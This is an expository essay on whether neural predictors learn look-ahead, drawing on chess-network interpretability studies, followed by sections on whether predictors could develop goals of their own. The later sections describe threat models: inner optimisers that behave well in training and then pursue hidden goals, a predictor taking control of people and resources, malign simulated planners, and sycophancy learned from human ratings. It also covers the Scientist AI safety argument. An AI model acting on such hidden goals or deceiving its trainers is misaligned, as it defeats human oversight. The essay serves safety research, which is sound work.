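Carlson's search marginal with Stockfish roughly doubles with each step up in rating, from 2.3 to 5.1 to 9.6 percent. This trend can't continue for long, because after four more doublings search would reduce the loss by more than 100 percent. The trend therefore doesn't show that search would be indispensable for predicting an agent stronger than any human.

In a more directly relevant experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained a network without search to predict the moves that Leela, a superhuman engine, chose after examining about 600 continuations per move. When the network played the move it rated most probable, it solved 93.5 percent of a set of chess puzzles and earned a rating of 2374 in a tournament against other programs that don't search deeply. When it instead searched one move deep, by evaluating the position after every legal move and picking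 the best, it solved 97.2 percent and its rating rose to 2466.

The network had therefore learned much of what Leela finds by searching, but even a very short search improved its play. Versions of Leela that combined full search with networks of the same design won tournaments that included Stockfish. These results measure playing strength, though, and Allie's results show that a program can match most of a player's moves and still be much weaker than that player. Without knowing how often the network predicted Leela's exact move, we can't say how much search would have improved its predictions.

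A superhuman machine would be easier to predict in some ways. It could play millions of games against itself to provide training data, whereas Carlson's main test had only 105 human players rated above 3000. Anyone with a copy of the program could also run it, including its search, to predict its moves.

Predicting a superhuman agent would be harder if the forecaster had no search as good as the agent's own. Stockfish, by contrast, is far stronger than the people Matilda predicts. Search quality seems to matter even for predicting the best human players. For those rated above 3000, Leela helped less than Stockfish, probably because Carlson ran it with a much weaker search. Below 3000, the two helped about equally.

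A chess program also has the rules and a known goal for its opponent, which is to win. A forecaster who doesn't know what a superhuman agent wants could search very well for the best way to reach a goal the agent doesn't have.

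## What has been found inside trained predictors

Maia-3 and the other imitation models without search might still have learned to look ahead within their own layers. Researchers have tested for this kind of lookahead by examining the internal calculations of neural networks, most of which learned to predict the choices of chess engines rather than people.

### Reading and changing activations

A network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a large set of numbers, called *activations*, from the previous set. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a fact from the activations, such as where a piece will land two moves later.

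A powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Complicated probes could recover the whole board from its activations, but it was unclear whether the network or the probe had computed it. Later work showed that a simple linear probe could also recover the board if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Researchers also check for this problem by training the same probe on a network with random weights.

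Even a reliable probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two nearly identical positions and copy some activations from one run into the other. In *ablation*, they set some activations to zero. When researchers edited the Othello network's internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

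### A network trained to predict a search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied these methods to a network from the chess engine Leela. The engine normally combines its network with a search program, but they studied the 15-layer network alone. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

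This network learned to predict the results of searches by a planner, an earlier Leela model. Looking ahead would help it match those results, so it is a good place to look for learned search. The findings may not apply to networks that learned from human games.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning first move and a solution at least three half-moves long (the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up). They removed puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network couldn't, which left about 22,500 hard tactical positions.

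Researchers patched in activations from slightly altered positions, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the follow-up move's landing square reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

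In a chess-playing network, one *attention head*, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to the landing square of the first move. Setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. A probe could read the follow-up move's landing square from the network with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

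This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves. However, patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect, although the reply matters most when forecasting a strategic agent. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. They also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a planner would.

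### Comparing lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the same network compares alternative lines of play. In 609 puzzles, the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Cruz also found effects from the player's moves at the fifth and seventh half-moves of a solution, though the effects at the seventh were weak.

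The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, for example to capture a sacrificed piece, but it mattered little when the player's follow-up landed on the square of the opponent's reply. Cruz concluded that the experiments couldn't determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

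In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network's calculations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable facts, such as which squares an enemy rook defends. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most probable moves. On average, the two moves shared only 7 percent of the combined features, so the network seems to evaluate candidate moves largely separately.

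In one position, the queen could give checkmate by capturing a pawn. When Lin and colleagues changed a feature so that the network treated the pawn as defended by a rook, the probability of the capture fell from 29 to 9 percent. The network's prediction therefore depended on the opponent's defences. But even before the change, the network gave another move a higher probability, 36 percent. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the checkmate.

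### Look-ahead that doesn't determine the output

A network can also find the right move and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would output if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

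The same tests found look-ahead in the puzzles the network got wrong. A probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for puzzles the network solved. But most of the solutions involved sacrifices, and the network usually switched to a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

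The network's training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on the same positions, and the search gave the correct move 93 percent of the weight on average. The network therefore mispredicted both the search's output and the best move. Finding look-ahead inside a predictor doesn't show that its forecasts depend mainly on it.

### Strong play without search at run time

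In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of 15 billion moves. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, without exploring any lines of play at run time. Most of the search had taken place before training, when Stockfish ran for the equivalent of 8,864 days to produce the evaluations.

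The network estimates the value of each legal move, and the player picks the move with the highest value. This is planning one move deep, but the network doesn't explicitly work through the opponent's replies.

Without search, the network was at first worse at solving puzzles than AlphaZero with 400 search simulations. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) closed that gap in *Stop Regressing* by changing how the network learned from the same data. Some of the apparent advantage of search therefore came from a weakness in the network's training.

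Performance was worse on unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to predict Stockfish's chosen moves. They left positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, out of training, then tested the network on some of them and on starting positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row.

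| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards with 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

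The drop in Chess960 is partly misleading, because many opening moves are about equally good. The failure on boards full of knights is more serious. The network had learned how knights move but not how to use so many of them, as we would expect if it relied on stored patterns. But it could also have looked ahead and then misjudged the strange positions it reached, so the failure doesn't rule out look-ahead.

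### Copying, patterns and imagined replies

In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), an image model predicts puzzle solutions by marking a move on a picture of the board. To test whether the model was copying similar puzzles from its training data, Razlighi and colleagues removed or shifted one piece and used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed.

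| Method | Keeps its move when that move is still best | Keeps its move when another is now best | Finds the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 82.3% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Copying the most similar training position | 36.2% | 32.1% | 6.7% |

The model was clearly doing more than copying, but a second test suggests that it was more likely using learned patterns that often indicate a good move than looking ahead step by step. Razlighi and colleagues sorted the puzzles by how deeply Stockfish had to search before it chose the solution. The model solved 68 percent of the puzzles that needed a depth of 1, 48 percent at depths 2 and 3, 38 percent at depths 6 to 9, and 39 percent at depths 10 to 30. If it had been following each line to its end, it should have done much worse on the deepest puzzles.

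A version that produces video also draws the opponent's reply. The reply it drew was the best one 51 percent of the time when its first move was correct, compared with 29 percent when its first move was wrong. The replies it drew after wrong moves made those moves look much better than they were. Razlighi and colleagues then forced the video to show either a strong or a weak reply. In each case, the model changed its first move in only 0.8 percent of 1,000 puzzles, so it wasn't using the drawn reply to choose its move.

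Similarly, a pricing model might forecast a rival's reply and a shop's earnings without using the first forecast to calculate the second. Asking a predictor to forecast the rival's reply is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether it plans on the rival's behalf.

### Networks trained only on human games

There is less evidence about networks that learned only from human games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studied a language model trained to predict the next character in records of real chess games, without being given the rules. Linear probes could recover the current board from its activations. The model also estimated the players' skill, and changing that internal estimate raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. Knowing the board and the players' skill helps to predict a person's move, but estimating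 them doesn't require looking ahead.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on game records sometimes outperformed every player in its data. The paper attributes this to *low-temperature sampling*, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often.

Suppose 60 percent of players find the right move in a position, and the rest split evenly between two mistakes. An accurate imitation model gives the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales them to add up to 1, so the model plays the right move about 98 percent of the time, even though the best forecast is still that a player has a 60 percent chance of finding it. This filters out the players' mistakes without any search, so playing better than the players it imitates isn't evidence that a model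 looks ahead.

Maia learned from human games too and reproduces some human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia recommended captures and checks more often than Leela did, which matches a known human preference for forceful moves. Monroe and colleagues found features in Maia-3 for tactical patterns such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. They describe this analysis as preliminary. A feature for forks on the current board doesn't show that Maia-3 represents future moves.

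### Why search has no sharp boundary

Having only 15 layers limits how far a network can follow a line of play one move after another. It also can't consider every line, since 30 legal moves in each position give 27,000 possible lines of just three half-moves. A network that looks ahead has to use patterns to pick out a few lines, as chess engines also do to save time.

Pattern recognition can also replace look-ahead. When a knight can attack the king and queen at once, a player can choose the attack by working out that the king must move and that the knight can then take the queen, or choose it immediately by recognising a fork. A network could also combine a pattern for "the opponent will capture here" with one for "that capture opens a path for the rook". Researchers could reasonably describe this combination as either pattern recognition or a short search.

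Whether a network can work out the consequences of each move or has only stored whole combinations matters most when a position requires a new combination of familiar moves. The first kind of network should be able to combine the moves, while the second should fail.

### An experiment on predicting people

Nobody appears to have run this test on a network that predicts people, but the existing methods could be combined to do it:

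1. Choose a combination, such as a rook sacrifice followed by a fork. Train a network like Maia-3 on human games, leaving out every position where the combination is available but keeping positions with only the sacrifice or only the fork.
2. Create pairs of positions that differ by one distant piece. In one, the combination works. In the other, that piece gives the opponent a reply that defeats it.
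3. Have players of different ratings choose moves in these positions, some quickly and some with plenty of time.
4. Compare the network's forecasts with the players' choices.
5. Use activation patching to swap information about the opponent's reply between the two positions.

If the network looks ahead, it should predict that strong players will make the sacrifice more often when it works, and swapping the information about the reply should reverse that prediction. If the network relies on stored combinations, it should give similar forecasts for both positions. The test needs data on players' choices because a network could find the best move and still be wrong about what people will do. If strong players make the sacrifice equally often in both positions, the test can't separate the two explanations.

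The positions would also have to look unfamiliar. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes one way to make them so, by placing pieces at random and using fewer pawns, since pawn structures carry most of the familiar patterns. A network of the same size trained on the full set of games would be a useful comparison, because if it also failed, the problem might be the strange positions rather than the missing combination.

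A simpler version could use the network that Zhu and colleagues trained on people's choices in two-player games. Researchers could change only the opponent's payoffs, so that the opponent's best option switches, and check whether the network's forecast for the first player changes as people's choices do. They could then probe the network's activations for the opponent's expected choice and patch them. This would directly test whether the network uses the opponent's best response to predict people's choices, and the games are small enough to check every step by hand.

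## Whether simulating planners gives a predictor goals of its own

If an experiment like this showed that a network forecasts a player's choice by working out the opponent's best response, the network would be planning, but toward the opponent's goal. The goal claim is that such a predictor also comes to choose its answers for their effects. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop AI without such hidden goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and tries to forecast the result. The footballer can make the forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

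### Deciding what to think about

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose which information to look for and which methods to try, and very few of the possible choices lead to a good answer. People tend to overlook this about themselves. Answering "7:30" when a friend asks the time depends on having bought a watch and on skills that took years to learn, even though it doesn't seem like pursuing a goal.

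Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, set out how these choices could become dangerous:

1. Good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention.
2. Those decisions serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over people and their resources.
4. The part of the system that directs attention will notice this and take control.

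They dispute the last two steps. Step 3 is most plausible for long-term goals, but a single prediction is over quickly. They mainly object that the attention director can't pursue a plan to take over the world without a model of how its choices affect the world.

Two models would fit the director's experience equally well. In the narrow model, its choices affect only the rest of the computation, which ends with a prediction. In the wide model, they also change the state of a particular computer on Earth, and so might affect people. Until the computation ends, none of the director's past choices has had a visible effect outside the computation. The narrow model is simpler and leaves out nothing that matters for accuracy, so a learning system should settle on it.

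One objection is that a predictor of human behaviour needs a good model of Earth anyway, and Earth includes the predictor's own computer, so the wide model would require nothing extra. Cohen and Hutter reply that choosing between actions requires knowing what each would lead to, including the ones not taken. A model of Earth covers only what actually happens there. To get the wide model, the system would also have to learn how each possible choice would change its computer, and this would not improve its predictions.

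This reply works well for a network that reads a question and outputs a probability. It is weaker for an oracle that uses the web while it works, because the oracle's choices affect the outside world before the computation ends. For example, a system that learned to post questions on forums would predict better if it modelled how people respond to its posts. The wide model would then be useful, though a system could still use it only to collect information.

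### Running a planner without carrying out its plan

Yudkowsky's shorter argument, from 2023, is that a system able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (planning) must contain the ability to do such reasoning. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the planning routine will then probably find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and control them.

One reply is that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose a routine's goal is to manufacture computers, and its available actions are keystrokes that can send emails and access a bank account. It outputs a list of keystrokes, and no computers get made unless something presses the keys. A predictor would use the list to forecast what a person with that goal would type.

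The exception is a routine whose available actions are writing values into the memory where it stores its output, because producing the plan would also carry it out. But a predictor calls the routine to find out what people will do, and people don't act by writing to the predictor's memory. Cohen and Hutter add that human planning is a bit lazy, so a predictor of humans has no obvious use for a routine that would take over the world to ensure a small result. This is less reassuring for a predictor of superhuman agents.

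The reply also doesn't apply once somebody connects the forecasts to real actions. If a program presses whichever keys the model predicts, it carries out the simulated person's plan. The goal still comes from that person, but the program can do harm, such as emptying someone's bank account.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a possibility in 2016 in which the simulated planners know that a predictor may be simulating them. A predictor considers many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings in another world are producing it. Those beings could match the data exactly for a long time and then insert a mistake that serves their interests. A predictor that took this explanation seriously would repeat the mistake, so a planner inside its model would have chosen the predictor's answer for the effect it would have.

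Cohen and Hutter object that the explanation is needlessly complicated. The beings would have to pick our world out of all the important worlds they could imitate, and then pick the place in it where the data came from. An explanation without the beings needs only those two choices, so it is simpler, and it fits the data equally well. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano thinks the argument is possibly, rather than probably, correct for future systems.

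### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano asked whether a language model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. In his example, a model could forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about it. If the written reasoning produces better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people use.

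Christiano thought each method had advantages. A direct forecast can use knowledge about news stories that the model has and people lack, while the written steps help the model just as they help people. A nearly perfect predictor would have little use for the written steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so which method matters more would remain an empirical question.

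Where the planning happens affects which kind of goals to worry about. If a model plans inside its network to make predictions, the planning serves accuracy, and the arguments about the attention director and the planning routine apply. If it plans by predicting a person's written reasoning, people can read the plan, but the model also reproduces that person's goals, as it would when predicting a consultant's report.

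Bengio and colleagues think that models trained to imitate people plausibly pick up human drives in this way, including self-preservation. Developers then usually train the models further on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the raters. A model that flatters its users after this training chooses its answers for their effects, but it could do so without ever having simulated a planner. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance doesn't cover systems trained by reward to plan over the long term, which they consider a serious threat.

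### A planner that training produces by accident

A predictor might also contain a planner whose goal is unrelated to accuracy or to anyone it models. In 2019 Hubinger and four co-authors described how training could produce such an *inner optimiser*, a part of the trained system that does its own planning. In an imitation model, the inner optimiser might imitate people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal once the model is in use.

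Cohen and Hutter have two replies. The first resembles their reply about attention. To deceive its trainers, the inner optimiser would need to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its answers during training affect how training changes it, and that its later answers will affect the world. The task requires none of these beliefs. A planner that helps with prediction can treat the computation as its whole environment and needs no view about which part of the world it is.

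The second reply is that training would gradually remove the inner optimiser. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the inner optimiser only approves the result. A part that always outputs "yes" would do the same job. Training adjusts every part of the network to improve the predictions, so it should repurpose the inner optimiser's parameters for more useful work. Similarly, if a network learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and then trains only on pictures, its ability to recognise artists will fade.

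Cohen and Hutter don't claim this settles the matter. The second reply depends on how the network is built, and it gets more complicated if the same parameters serve both the inner optimiser and the imitation. They also point out that the 2019 paper's examples of deception involved systems trained by reward, so it gave little direct support for the worry about imitation models. Their own case also rests on argument rather than experiments. Experiments would have to show how quickly training would remove an inner optimiser, and whether it would do so before people used the model.

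In later work, Hubinger and colleagues saw substantially more hope of getting a model to pursue its training objective if that objective is prediction, because prediction is a simple objective.

### The Scientist AI argument

Cohen and Hutter mostly explain why existing stories about dangerous imitation models fail. Bengio and colleagues instead propose a way to train a predictor so that it is unlikely to develop goals. They introduced this design, Scientist AI, in 2025 and gave a more formal safety argument in a 2026 paper. The argument starts by distinguishing a system that honestly predicts what agents will do from an agent that makes predictions to influence events. An honest predictor can forecast that a con artist will lie, and even who will believe the lie, without having any reason to lie itself.

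The method works like this:

1. **Separate facts from claims.** The training data records measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. It records almost everything else as something that somebody said. A web page that says the Earth is flat becomes the fact that a certain group made this claim in a certain year.
2. **Estimate whether the claims are true.** For each claim, the predictor estimates the probability that it is true and uses this to help explain why people made it. It therefore learns to answer "Is this true?" as well as "What would someone say?"
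3. **Set one target for training.** The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follow from the training data and some broad starting assumptions. The predictor's loss is zero only if it matches these probabilities.
4. **Ignore the effects of answers.** Training never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers can add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as ordinary records.
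5. **Check each answer before releasing it.** Separate code asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

LawZero illustrates the last step with a question about whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55 percent chance of working and estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The code therefore refuses to answer. Like the code that chooses among self-consistent forecasts, this code follows a rule that people can inspect.

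The requirement in step 4 matters most when several forecasts would all come true. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast influences the next move, and any stated chance of a rise between 25 and 75 percent turns out to be right. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast a 75 percent chance of a rise whenever the number was below 10 and a 25 percent chance whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy would not reveal the steering.

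Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry condition to rule out some kinds of steering by a predictor. If nothing in the data or the starting assumptions distinguishes up from down, the predicted probability of a rise at 5 must equal that of a fall at −5. This excludes a predictor that steers towards 10, which forecasts a probable rise at both points, but not one that steers towards 0. Even a well-trained predictor can break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they require only that the training process treat the two directions alike.

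### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached the Bayesian posterior exactly, the predictor would have no separate goals. Real training does not reach it, and two predictors with the same loss can make very different errors. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the check in place would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with using a predictor that never answers. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

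The theorem groups predictors into bands with about the same loss, and its bound is the product of two numbers:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when their parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors in any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

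For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that share by at most a factor of 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could raise the share by a factor of a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. Whether the theorem is reassuring therefore depends on the share of dangerous predictors and how much training can raise it.

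Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 risky replies to each. The predictor checks every reply, so it would have to misjudge all 10,000 in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made every error would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

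However, the errors may well not be independent. A predictor with one false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in 100 had that belief, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation only illustrates the scale and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

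Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards the effects of answers, so it has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does reward. This would be hard to check, because almost all networks with random parameters predict badly, and random sampling wouldn't find enough accurate ones to measure how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

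### What remains unproved

The safety argument relies on several other assumptions besides the size of these two numbers:

- The Bayesian posterior itself has to be safe to use with the check in place. The data might not contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and many small risks could add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and the increases simply added up, its probability could rise from 0.01 percent to about 1.5 percent.
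- Nobody must have chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the result.
- The predictor has to learn what statements of fact mean, even on subjects where its data consists almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this because the truth of a claim often explains why many different people make it, but they present it as something to test.
- The training process has to satisfy the symmetry condition, which is hard to check from the outside. Bengio and colleagues have not fully worked out how this condition relates to the simpler rule against rewarding effects.

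They also don't give an algorithm for separating facts from claims. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, but not deliberate misuse of it, agents built around it, or its interactions with other predictors.

The worry about an inner optimiser is also only partly resolved. The predictor is designed to support its forecasts with statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, so a false explanation should conflict with other things it has learned. But a network may contain information that can't be put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser could, in principle, give coherent explanations while lowering the risk estimates that matter for its plan. They reply that this would require coordinated errors, which the theorem makes improbable. The strength of this reply depends on how strong the argument is that C_bad and R_shell are small.

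Whether a predictor develops goals of its own also depends on which questions it faces in training. An inner optimiser that made errors only on questions that rarely came up in training would have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, including every kind of question whose answer could affect the harm they want to prevent. It is hard to see how developers could be sure they had covered every kind.

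### Criticism of Scientist AI

Forum users criticised the 2025 version of the plan before the theorem appeared. Raymond D argued that it drew too sharp a line between systems that are agents and systems that aren't. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it rates best, though the program hasn't changed. The example supports the claim that this line is blurred more than the claim that a predictor gains goals of its own, because the ratings don't depend on whether anyone will play the moves. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* also treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's ability to act, its goals and its intelligence.

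Raymond D also thought that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. The first point also challenges Cohen and Hutter's argument that a planner inside a predictor doesn't need beliefs about what it is. The theorem partly answers the second. Errors would have to form a coordinated pattern to act like a harmful goal, and Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare, but they haven't proved it.

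*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. Following that plan could be dangerous even if the predictor had no goals. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, since the same correlation can have several causal explanations. One commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects. The training data would also include results from human experiments, though a system limited to those may learn more slowly than one that can run its own.

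In an interview Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said that people can turn an honest predictor into an agent. They would use Karnofsky's loop and add a safety goal to the user's own, and both goals come from people rather than from the predictor. Bengio said that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the July paper leaves that for future work. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.
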